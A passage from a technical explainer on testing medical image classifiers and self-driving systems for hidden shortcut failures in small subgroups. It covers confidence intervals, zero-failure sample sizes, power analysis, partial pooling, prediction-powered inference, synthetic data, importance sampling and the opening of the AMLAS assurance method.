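A shortcut can also create a gap between groups that have nothing to do with the cue. Several studies had found that pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, and nobody had explained why. Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery and found that drains were unevenly distributed between the best and worst clusters. In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. When the researchers equalised the share of drains in the test set, the gap between the sexes was no longer statistically significant (p > 0.1, against p < 0.001 before). This makes drains a more likely cause than differences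 in anatomy, although it does not prove that the gap disappeared.

The same method revealed another possible shortcut, heart monitor wires, in a classifier for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Among patients without the condition, wires were visible in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with it, they were visible in 50% of the worst and 99% of the best. This is the pattern a shortcut would produce, but the researchers, who were not radiologists, labelled the wires themselves and did not test the effect of removing the wires from an image.

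### When equal scores mislead

Equal performance across subgroups does not rule out a shortcut. In Olesen and colleagues' balanced test, the classifier performed similarly on men and women, but it was unchanged and still gave higher scores to images with drains. It would therefore do worse on untreated patients of both sexes.

Groups can also have nearly the same AUROC but very different error rates, which a developer who compares only AUROCs would miss. In the 2026 study by Bissoto and colleagues, a classifier's AUROC for detecting an enlarged heart was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for white patients. At the threshold the researchers used, however, it detected 60% of the cases among Black patients and 43% among white patients. Its false alarm rates were 11% and 6%, respectively.

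Labels can hide a gap between subgroups as well as create one. If doctors overlook a disease more often in women, and the overlooked cases are labelled healthy, a classifier trained on these labels may learn to overlook the same cases. Its measured sensitivity could still be equal for both sexes, because the test counts only the women whose disease a doctor recognised. Developers can find such a gap only with more reliable evidence of who had the disease, such as a biopsy or the patient's later medical history.

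## How many cases a subgroup test needs

Developers who have chosen their subgroups and checked the labels still need enough cases in each subgroup. Sensitivity depends only on the diseased cases and specificity only on the healthy ones, so a subgroup with many images can still contain too few diseased cases to measure sensitivity precisely. When Bissoto and colleagues tested an enlarged-heart classifier, 908 images showed a lung lesion. The classifier's accuracy on them was 92%, give or take 2 percentage points, but its sensitivity was 44%, give or take 11. A sample of 75 diseased cases would produce about that much uncertainty.

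### The interval around a measured sensitivity

Suppose a classifier detects 38 of the 40 diseased patients in a subgroup. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but another 40 patients could easily have given a different figure. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the measured proportion, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. Here it runs from 88.2% to 101.8%, and a sensitivity above 100% is impossible. If the classifier had detected all 40 patients, p̂(1 − p̂) would be zero and the interval would shrink to exactly 100%, as if 40 patients had proved that the classifier never misses anyone.

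The Wald interval fails near 100% because it calculates the uncertainty from the measured proportion. An interval that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927 calculates it from each possible true value p instead. It keeps every p for which the measured result would not be surprising:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p, with x detected cases, gives

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

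For 38 of 40, the interval is 91.1% ± 7.6 points, or 83.5% to 98.6%. For 40 of 40, it runs from 91.2% to 100%.

If the true sensitivity is 95% and each test has 40 cases, the Wilson interval contains the true value in 95% of tests and the Wald interval in only 87%. Adding cases does not reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates that for a true rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval contains the true value 94.5% of the time with 591 cases but 79.2% of the time with 592. It recommends the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian interval for 40 cases or fewer.

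### How many cases medical imaging studies need

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) tested the common interval methods on medical images. Half of their study covered classification, with 19 models on each of 12 tasks, including X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. For each model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's real outputs and treated that distribution as the truth. They drew thousands of artificial test sets of various sizes from it and counted how often each method's interval contained the true score.

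An interval 0.1 wide, such as 75% to 85%, typically took about 250 cases. For balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight, an interval 0.05 wide took about 1,000, and for the AUROC even 1,000 were not enough. With 10 cases, the typical interval was about 0.5 wide. The Wilson formula also gives about 250 cases for an interval 0.1 wide when the proportion is about 80%, but only about 85 when it is 95%, because results vary less when the proportion is near 0% or 100%.

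The Wilson interval was the most reliable method for accuracy in very small test sets. With 10 cases, it contained the true value close to 95% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for two common versions of the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test cases. Above about 25 cases, the difference hardly mattered. Most of the serious failures involved test sets where some categories were much rarer than others. Balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases as ordinary accuracy before its intervals became reliable.

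These figures are typical, but André and colleagues found that the number of cases needed varied from dozens to thousands. The figures are also for a single overall score, so a developer who wants the same precision in six subgroups needs that many cases in each.

### When the classifier misses nothing

If the true miss rate is r, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

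(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is about 3/n. The exact equation gives the number of cases a developer needs to support a claim that the miss rate is below a chosen limit:

| Claimed limit on the miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

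A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 2%, it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how many cases to use and how many misses to allow. If they correct the model after a miss and retest it on the same 59 cases, the rule no longer applies, because those cases have influenced the model.

Suppose a subgroup makes up 5% of patients and 2% of its members have the disease. One patient in 1,000 is then a diseased member of the subgroup, so a hospital would have to screen about 59,000 people to find 59 such cases. Supporting a miss rate below 1% would take about 299,000 people. Those 59,000 people would also include about 2,900 healthy members of the subgroup, enough to measure a specificity of 90% to within about one percentage point. Estimates of sensitivity in a small subgroup can therefore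 be very uncertain even when specificity is measured precisely.

### The same rule on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as a case and each death as a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To support the claim that a self-driving fleet's rate is no higher, it would have to drive

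ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. A fleet of 3,000 would need about five months, but the number of miles would be the same.

The requirement grows once the cars have some failures, and it shrinks for more common events:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
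|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row would give the cars an 80% chance of demonstrating their lower death rate. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, they would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

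Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculations assume that the rates for human drivers are known and fixed. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. They conclude that developers also need other evidence, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios.

The calculation pools all driving, so a shortcut that fails only in fog could go unnoticed. If 1% of a fleet's miles were in fog, the fleet would have to drive 27.5 billion miles to log 275 million in fog.

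### What breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini made this point in a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He accepts that distance without an accident is slow to accumulate into strong evidence, but describes the premise as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A software update changes the system, so strictly the count restarts at zero unless the developer has other evidence that the update could not have made the car less safe. Moving the cars to a snowier city changes how they are used. Similarly, retraining a medical classifier changes the system, and a new scanner changes the way it is used.

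The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, meaning that one result does not help predict another. Two X-rays of the same patient usually violate this assumption, because they show the same body and often the same chest drain. André and colleagues warn that treating such related cases as independent generally makes intervals too narrow, but they did not study by how much.

A common approximation divides the number of images by

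1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. Suppose the 40 images in the first example came from 10 patients with four images each, and ρ was 0.8. The divisor is then 3.4, so the 40 images carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens from 83.5%–98.6% to roughly 68%–99%.

The problem is worse with video, because a camera recording ten frames a second takes 30 very similar frames of a pedestrian who is in view for three seconds. If ρ is 0.9, 60 frames of two pedestrians count as about two cases. A developer who finds no misses in those frames has almost no evidence about other pedestrians, whereas 60 independent cases without a miss would support a miss rate below 5%. Developers can avoid the problem by counting each patient or encounter once, or by keeping all the images and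 using a bootstrap that resamples whole patients or whole drives.

For shortcuts, the relevant cluster is often the hospital. A test on 3,000 patients from three hospitals may measure sensitivity in those hospitals precisely, but it provides only three observations of how the classifier performs in a new hospital. If it worked in all three, and they were a random sample of hospitals, it could still fail in up to 63% of hospitals under the zero-failure rule. A developer would need 59 hospitals without a failure to support a claim that the classifier fails in fewer than 5% of hospitals.

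### Detecting a difference between groups

Comparing two groups takes more cases than measuring one, because both measurements are uncertain. The power of a test is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a difference of a given size exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases, where p₁ and p₂ are the true sensitivities. If they are 90% and 80%, each group needs about 200 diseased cases. For 90% and 85% the number is about 680, and for 90% and 88% about 3,800. With only 40 in each group, the test has about a 24% chance of detecting the ten-point gap.

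*KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict clinical risks, shows that real subgroups can be far too small for such a test. In its simulations, the power to detect a gap of 0.05 in error rates was 9% with 500 patients per group and 73% with 8,000. None of the 78 subgroups in its data had 8,000 patients, and the median had 308. The required group size is larger than the 680 above, probably because only patients who had the predicted outcome count towards the measure. Some tuberculosis datasets have the same shortage of cases.

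In very small groups, even an extreme result may not be statistically significant. Suppose a model gives half of all people an unfavourable answer. If all four members of a small group get one, the result is still not significant, because chance alone would produce it one time in 16. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calls the range of group sizes where this happens the "no-power" zone. By its calculation, at least nine members of a group of 10 would need an unfavourable answer for the result to be significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also says that a group of a few people may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap looks. Developers then need more cases or partial pooling, which also uses results from other groups.

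Testing many groups requires even more cases per group. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to limit false alarms, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each is tested at the 0.25% level, and detecting the ten-point gap with 80% power takes about 370 cases per group instead of about 200. The correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, as women and women over 60 do. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap to bound performance for many groups at once.

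### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose a classifier detects 38 of 40 diseased men and 34 of 40 diseased women. The ten-percentage-point difference is not statistically significant. But its 95% interval, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 4 points in women's favour to about 25 in men's, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one.

With an ordinary significance test, developers also benefit from collecting too little data, because a small test rarely finds a significant gap. With a non-inferiority test, too little data makes it harder for them to pass. The developer sets a margin before the test, such as five points, and may claim that women's sensitivity is no more than five points lower than men's only if the whole confidence interval for the gap stays within that margin. In this example the interval extends to 25 points, so the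 claim fails. If the true sensitivity were 90% for both sexes, the developer would need about 565 diseased patients of each sex for an 80% chance of passing.

Requiring every group to pass makes the test even harder to pass. With ten independent comparisons and 80% power in each, a classifier that performs equally well in every group has only an 11% chance of passing them all.

Kalra and Paddock suggest the same kind of test for self-driving cars, if society agreed to allow cars that were probably better than human drivers but might be slightly worse. Such a test could need fewer miles. The number saved depends on the margin, which people have to choose by judging how much harm is acceptable. In the medical example, a margin of 20 points would reduce the requirement from 565 patients of each sex to about 35, but the classifier could then pass even if it missed nearly 20 more of every 100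 diseased women than of every 100 diseased men.

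## Estimating subgroup performance when rare cases are scarce

Developers often cannot collect the 59 or 200 diseased cases per subgroup required by the calculations above. They can actively search for rare cases and supplement the few they have with information from other subgroups, another model's labels, synthetic images or simulated drives. These methods require assumptions that simply counting detected cases does not, and a shortcut can violate several of them.

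### Enriching the test set

In an earlier example, a classifier detected 95% of cases of a disease's common form and 60% of cases of its rare form, which made up 6% of diseased cases. If experts can label 600 diseased cases, a random sample will include about 36 with the rare form, and the measured sensitivity for that form will be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. If the developer instead searches archives until the test set has 300 cases of each form, the uncertainty falls to about 5.5 points.

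The enriched set gives a misleading overall figure, because the rare form now makes up half of it. The classifier detects 285 + 180 = 465 of the 600 cases, or 77.5%. To recover the sensitivity among ordinary patients, the developer weights each group by its share of the population:

overall sensitivity = 0.94 × 95% + 0.06 × 60% = 92.9%

This requires knowing the population shares. The overall estimate also becomes slightly less precise (±2.3 points, compared with ±2.1 for a random sample of 600) because fewer of the cases are of the common form.

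The bigger risk is in how the developer finds the extra cases. Searching radiology reports for the name of the disease returns only cases that a radiologist recognised, which are probably easier than the ones radiologists missed. If the extra cases come from a specialist hospital and the healthy images from elsewhere, the test set has the same fault as the early COVID-19 collections, and a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital. Developers therefore need to take diseased and healthy cases from the same places and find them by a method that does not depend on how visible the disease is, such as checking later biopsy results.

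Some developers choose cases by the classifier's own output, because disease is more common among flagged images. They must weight each case by 1 divided by its chance of selection. In the earlier screening example, the classifier flagged 1,080 of 10,000 people, including 90 of the 100 who were ill. Suppose experts check all the flagged scans and a random tenth of the 8,920 cleared ones, so each missed case they find counts as ten. On average they find one, which gives the correct sensitivity of 90/(90 + 10) = 90%. But they have a 35% chance of finding none and reporting 100%, and if they find three they will report 75%. The estimate depends on a few heavily weighted cases, so it is much less certain than one would expect from 1,972 labelled scans.

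### Partial pooling

When no more cases of a rare subgroup exist, developers can estimate a classifier's performance on it partly from other subgroups, because performance is usually similar across them. Partial pooling does this by combining the subgroup's own result with a prediction based on the rest of the data.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, do this by modelling the classifier's scores:

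1. Fit a statistical model that predicts the classifier's score from the patient's true diagnosis, subgroup and other recorded details.
2. Test how well this evaluation model predicts the scores of patients left out of the fit. Compare it with a smoothed curve drawn from each subgroup's own scores. If the evaluation model does worse, revise it or go back to the raw figures.
3. Simulate many scores per patient from the model and compute the AUROC or false-alarm rate in each subgroup from them.
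4. Repeat the calculation on resampled data to get confidence intervals.

They tested the method on a model that predicts whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital. They estimated subgroup performance from samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with results from 96,229 admissions, which they treated as the truth. The method improved on raw estimates most in the smallest groups. However, in simulations where combinations of attributes, such as race with age, affected the scores, an evaluation model that ignored those combinations gave AUROC estimates that were less accurate than the raw estimates were. Step 2 detected the problem in that case.

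Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, model the performance measure directly. They used the same diabetes records and drew test sets of 5,000 patients. Only 6 of these were Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race had fewer than 25 patients. Their method estimates a group's performance as θ₀ + θ·φ, where φ lists the group's attributes and θ holds the effect of each. It chooses the effects that minimise

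Σ (1/σ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φ − Z)² + λ × Σ|θ|

Z is the performance measured in a group, σ² is the variance of that measurement, and the first sum runs over all groups. The list φ includes each attribute separately as well as the exact combination, so Hispanic patients, women and patients over 80 in other groups all contribute to the estimate for the six. The method returns the raw figures when λ is zero and gives every group the same average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose the value in between that best predicts data left out of the fit.

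Their estimates were much more accurate than the raw ones for groups of 25 or fewer, and also more accurate than model-based metrics. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the ordinary ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Model-based metrics gave even narrower intervals, but these missed the true value too often.

A simpler method, empirical Bayes, did about as well as structured regression. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, give the formula

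estimate = w × (group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (rate expected from the other data), with w = A/(A + σ²)

where A is the variance of the true rates around the expected ones and σ² is again the variance of the group's own measurement. A large group has a small σ², so its own data dominate.

Take a classifier with an average sensitivity of 90% across subgroups and a standard deviation of 5 points between them, so that A = 0.05² = 0.0025. In one subgroup it detects 14 of 20 diseased patients, or 70%. For 20 cases and a true rate of 90%, σ² = 0.9 × 0.1/20 = 0.0045. The group's own data therefore get a weight of 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0045) = 0.36, and the estimate is 0.36 × 70% + 0.64 × 90% ≈ 83%. If the classifier kept detecting 70% as more cases came in, the estimate would gradually approach that figure:

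| Detected | Weight of the group's own data | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 0.36 | 83% |
| 35 of 50 | 0.58 | 78% |
| 140 of 200 | 0.85 | 73% |

The result also depends on how the developer calculates σ². Fogliato and colleagues use the group's measured rate instead of the average, which gives σ² = 0.7 × 0.3/20 = 0.0105, a weight of 0.19 and an estimate of 86%.

Most of their tests measured how accurately language models answered questions on different topics. Empirical Bayes estimates had an average squared error about 30% lower than raw estimates, and their confidence intervals were about 20% narrower. They also tested image classifiers on groups of 20 images, and empirical Bayes was again more precise than the raw estimates on most datasets. Where accuracy differed greatly between groups, the empirical Bayes estimates stayed close to the raw ones and improved on them only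 slightly.

### How pooling can hide a failure

The pooled estimate of 83% is a good guess if the subgroup is similar to many others and its measured sensitivity was low by chance. If its true sensitivity is 70%, pooling has hidden most of the failure, and a developer who requires at least 80% in every subgroup would wrongly pass it.

The usual measure of uncertainty would not reveal the mistake either. The interval around the pooled estimate, calculated under the formula's assumptions, runs from about 75% to 91%, which excludes the true value of 70%. The Wilson interval for 14 of 20 runs from 48% to 85%, which includes the true value and excludes the average of 90%. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would detect 14 or fewer of 20 patients only about 1% of the time.

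The formula overrides this evidence because it is based on the assumption that true sensitivities follow a bell curve around the average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a group at 70% lies four standard deviations below the average, and the curve implies that only about one group in 30,000 would be that low. But a shortcut can easily produce such a group. If a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest drains, its sensitivity for untreated patients doesn't follow the same distribution, because they lack the cue it uses for everyone else.

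Fogliato and colleagues warn that their 95% intervals are valid only on average across groups, so the interval for the worst group can usually be wrong even when the average holds. They also advise against the method when only a few groups are of interest, because it minimises the average error over all of them. This is often the case in safety testing, where the developer is mainly looking for the one group on which the classifier fails.

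Herlihy and colleagues saw the same pull towards the average in speech recognition. Error rates were highest for Black men and lowest for white women, and structured regression moved both estimates towards the mean. The shift was larger when the researchers counted each of the 105 speakers once instead of treating all 4,282 recordings as independent. This is correct for a method that gives small samples less weight, but it means pooling moves a poor result towards the average most when a group has the fewest people.

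Developers should therefore report the raw count and its interval next to every pooled estimate. A reader who sees "14 of 20 detected; pooled estimate 83%" can tell that most of the reassurance comes from data on other patients. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which concerns clinical models, also uses such pooling only as a secondary analysis. Drug trials face a similar problem when they estimate a treatment's effect in small subgroups. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulatory guidance has proposed pooling for these estimates, and evidence from pairs of identical trials suggests that it can predict better than standard methods. This supports pooling for typical groups, but drug trials have no equivalent of a cue that is present in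 most groups and absent in one.

Pooling works better if the developer records the suspected cue and includes it among the attributes. The estimate for untreated men then draws mainly on data from untreated women and untreated older patients, not from patients with drains. This helps only with cues that somebody already suspects.

### Labels from another model

A hospital may have plenty of images from a subgroup but too little expert time to label them. Another model can label them cheaply, but its errors would bias the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct this bias with a small sample that experts have labelled:

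estimate = average of the model's labels on the N unlabelled cases + average of (expert's label − model's label) on the n labelled cases

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the model's labels/N)

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often a classifier is right in a subgroup with 2,000 unlabelled images and 100 labelled by experts. According to the second model's labels, the classifier is right on 92% of the unlabelled images and 93 of the labelled ones. The experts' labels show that it is right on only 88 of the labelled ones, and in all five disagreements the second model's label wrongly counted the classifier as right. Subtracting these 5 percentage points from 92% gives an estimate of 87%, give or take 4.4 points. The 100 expert labels alone would give 88%, give or take 6.4 points. Adding the second model's labels narrows the margin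 of error about as much as another 106 expert labels would.

The correction can work even if the second model is inaccurate. If the model relies on the same shortcut as the classifier under test, its labels will often match the classifier's wrong answers. Comparing its labels with the experts' labels in the sample measures this error so that the formula can subtract it, but the interval becomes wider. The correction does require the expert-labelled and unlabelled images to come from the same population. If they come from different hospitals, the model may make different errors at each, and the correction will be wrong.

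Prediction-powered inference saves fewer expert labels when the disease is rare. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unlabelled cases are plentiful, the method reduces the number of expert labels needed by a share of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. For a labelling model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, R² is 0.64 if half of the patients are ill, so by this formula a study of how common the disease is needs about 64% fewer expert labels. If 1% are ill, R² is only 0.07, because most of the model's positive labels are false alarms.

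Chen and colleagues found that labelling models only slightly reduced the need for expert labels in a collection of 33,126 skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. To detect a one-percentage-point change in the share of melanomas, a study would need 1,334 expert labels without a model. With 10,000 unlabelled images and the best of three labelling models, which had an AUROC of 0.83, it would still need 1,296. Estimating a classifier's sensitivity to melanoma is harder still, because sensitivity is the share of images that show melanoma and are flagged, divided by the share that show melanoma, and the developer has to estimate both.

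A common refinement multiplies the model's labels by a factor λ, which is close to zero when those labels are uninformative. This is guaranteed to do no worse than using the expert labels alone, but only for large samples, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few expert labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that for normally distributed data, the refinement helps only if the correlation between the model's and experts' labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert labels. With 20 expert labels, this threshold is 0.24. It rises to 0.35 if the developer uses half the labels to estimate λ and the other half to estimate the average, but without this split the confidence intervals tend to be too narrow. Chen and colleagues also found their planning formulas least reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 labels, so the method is weakest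 for the smallest subgroups.

Developers with a fixed budget for expert labels also have to divide it between groups. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) describes a way to do this and tests it on chest X-rays and on tissue slides from Black and white women with breast cancer. The slide classifier was trained on only 186 samples and made many errors, but using its labels still reduced the number of expert labels needed. The slide test compared how common one cancer subtype was in the two groups, which is easier to estimate than a classifier's sensitivity in each group.

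### Synthetic and edited images

Developers can also create the images they lack. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have built two such test sets from physical and anatomical models instead of training a generator on patients' images. In *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) simulated X-rays passing through digital breasts with four levels of density, with and without a mass. The developer knows exactly where the mass is and can change one property at a time, such as breast density or radiation dose. As the researchers expected, the AI model they tested performed worse on denser breasts and better on denser masses.

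Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2024) did the same for skin in *S-SYNTH*. They could vary skin colour, hair, blood content and lesion shape, and they used the images to develop and test models that outline lesions. The results showed similar trends to those on real photographs.

The skin study's comparison with real photographs is a stronger check than agreement with expectations, but both checks test only trends. If a model does worse on hairier skin in both synthetic and real images, the developer can use synthetic images to find which conditions cause trouble. Neither check shows that a model with 85% sensitivity on synthetic images would also have 85% sensitivity on patients. The skin study also tested outlining lesions, which is a different task from deciding whether they are malignant.

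Editing real images leaves less to simulate. A developer with few untreated pneumothorax patients could erase the drains from X-rays of treated ones and count how many cases the classifier then misses. A large increase in missed cases would be good evidence that the classifier relies on drains, provided that erasing similar-sized patches elsewhere had little effect. But this would not measure the classifier's sensitivity for untreated patients. A drain lets the lung re-expand, so an edited X-ray may show a smaller pneumothorax than an untreated patient would have.

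Edited and generated images can also contain traces that affect the classifier, such as the unusual contrast of the generated X-rays mentioned earlier. If developers have real images without the erased object, they can check whether performance also falls on those, as Shetty and colleagues did with photographs without cars.

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) trains a generator on real data and uses its synthetic data to estimate performance in small subgroups defined by combinations of attributes. On a standard census dataset, its estimates were more accurate than those from the real test data alone, and it correctly identified the groups where the model did worst. But if the training data includes only 20 patients from a subgroup, the generator has to rely on other patients to model that subgroup, so it makes the same kind of assumption as partial pooling and can hide the same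 failures.

The small number of real cases also limits how well anyone can check a synthetic test. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of 1,000 synthetic cases. If it detects only 14 of 20 real ones, the developer should reject the synthetic figure. If it detects 18 of 20, the two rates agree, but the real cases are still compatible with any sensitivity between 70% and 97%. Creating another 10,000 synthetic images would not narrow that range.

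### Searching for failures in simulation

For driving systems, developers can simulate whole encounters and search for those that end in a crash. A search program changes details such as a pedestrian's speed or the position of a parked van, keeps the versions that bring the car closer to a collision, and repeats. This can find failures that random driving would take years to produce. But finding 50 crashes this way doesn't show how often the car would crash on real roads, because the program favors encounters that are likely to end in a crash.

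Importance sampling turns deliberately dangerous simulations into an estimate of the real rate. The developer draws encounters x from a distribution q that contains more danger than the real distribution p, and corrects for this with a weight:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ [1 if the car fails in encounter x, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the car fails in 20% of those and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then 2 in 100,000, and a developer who ran 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably see no failures. If the pedestrian instead steps out in half of the simulations, about 100 of the 1,000 end in failure. Each failure is weighted by the event's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which equals the true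 rate. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 5.6 million encounters for the same precision, about 5,600 times as many.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, achieved gains of this size with real traffic data. They modelled how human drivers in Michigan cut in front of other cars, then made the dangerous cut-ins more frequent in simulation. Estimating conflicts, crashes and injuries this way took 2,000 to 20,000 times less driving. The automated car was also a computer model, and the scenarios consisted of positions and speeds, so the speed-up applies to testing how the car reacts, not whether a camera network recognises what is in front of it.

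The method can also give a precise but wrong answer if the simulations rarely include the scenes where the detector fails. In the van example, suppose the detector also misses pedestrians in front of a particular kind of wall, and that this happens in 4 of every 100,000 encounters without a van. The true failure rate is then 6 in 100,000. The 500 simulations without a van have only a 2% chance of including one of these failures, so the estimate will almost certainly stay near 2 in 100,000, with the same small standard error. Unsuspected shortcuts cause failures of this kind. Developers can reduce the risk by spending some of their simulations on ordinary scenes with widely varied backgrounds, and by using any failures they find on real roads to revise q.

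An error in p also makes the estimated failure rate wrong, and running more simulations does not correct it. If pedestrians step out from behind vans twice as often as the developer assumed, the true failure rate is twice the estimate.

Simulated camera images also differ from real ones. Real cameras produce glare, noise, motion blur and compression marks that a simulator may omit or draw too neatly, and a detector may find simulated pedestrians easier or harder to recognise than real ones. A simulator that reuses a few dozen human figures and street backgrounds can also introduce shortcut cues of its own. Developers can test for these problems by rebuilding recorded drives in the simulator and comparing the detector's output on the real and simulated versions. The results should match on individual misses as well as on the overall miss rate, because a detector can miss 5% of pedestrians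 in both versions but different ones in each. This check works well for common scenes. It is harder to run for rare ones, such as a child in fog at dusk, because the shortage of recordings that led developers to use a simulator may also leave them with almost nothing to rebuild.

### When the evidence is still too weak

A developer who has tried these methods may still not be able to rule out a dangerous miss rate in some subgroup. The simplest response is to restrict the product's use. A hospital can withhold a classifier from children, and a carmaker can prevent a driving system from operating in fog, with a matching change to the product's labelling. This works only if someone or something can reliably recognise the excluded cases. Age is in the patient's record, but a hidden subgroup is by definition unrecorded, and a camera that cannot see through fog may also fail to detect the fog.

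Another option is to keep the classifier running and have a person decide the doubtful cases. If the subgroup makes up 5% of the 10,000 people screened, radiologists have to read 500 scans without relying on the classifier. They should read each scan before seeing its output, since a confident "healthy" may influence them. Their sensitivity in the subgroup also needs measuring, because cases that are hard for the classifier may be hard for them too. A driver has far less time than a radiologist and, as in the Tempe crash, may not be watching the road. A vehicle therefore has to slow down or stop by itself, or hand over control well before it reaches conditions it cannot handle.

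Both options leave the subgroup untested, so the developer also needs a plan for collecting cases. The classifier can run in the background on every patient without doctors seeing its output, so it doesn't affect care while the hospital builds a test set from its own population. In the earlier example, where one patient in 1,000 is a diseased member of the subgroup, a hospital that screens 20,000 people a year would need about three years to collect 59 such cases. Several hospitals together could collect them faster and also test whether the result holds in more than one place. Carmakers can likewise run a new detector in the background while people drive, and save the scenes where it disagrees with the driver or the radar. These scenes help the carmaker find failures, but to estimate a miss rate it also needs a random sample of the scenes without disagreements, because the detector and the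 driver may have overlooked the same pedestrian.

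## How an assurance argument is built and where shortcuts weaken it

A developer may have subgroup counts, pooled estimates, simulations and tests for shortcuts, each with its own weaknesses. In an assurance argument, often called a safety case, the developer explains why this evidence is enough to justify using the system for a stated purpose.

An assurance argument is the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. The claim might be that "the classifier misses fewer than 5% of untreated pneumothoraces at hospitals with these scanners", and the evidence might be a test in which it detected the untreated pneumothorax in all 59 patients who had one. The argument has to explain why those 59 patients resemble future ones. It rests on assumptions, which the developer takes as true without supporting them, for example that the radiologists' labels are correct. Residual doubt is whatever remains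 unresolved, such as whether the result would hold after a scanner upgrade.

A test report contains only the evidence, such as 59 detections out of 59, and not the reasons why the result should carry over to another hospital. A certificate records an assessor's judgement that a product or process meets a standard, but its readers may not see the assessor's reasoning or doubts.

### The six stages of AMLAS

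Researchers at the University of York developed a widely cited method for building such arguments. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, take the safety requirements of the whole system as given and divide the work on its machine-learning component into six stages. Each stage must produce a part of the argument, along with these documents and data:

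| Stage | What it must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that the component has to meet, given the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and a check that they fit the system's needs |
| 3. Data | Requirements for relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data; separate development, internal test and verification sets; a log of how the team made them; a check against the requirements |
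| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions and the internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on the verification set, and a log showing that the developers never saw it |
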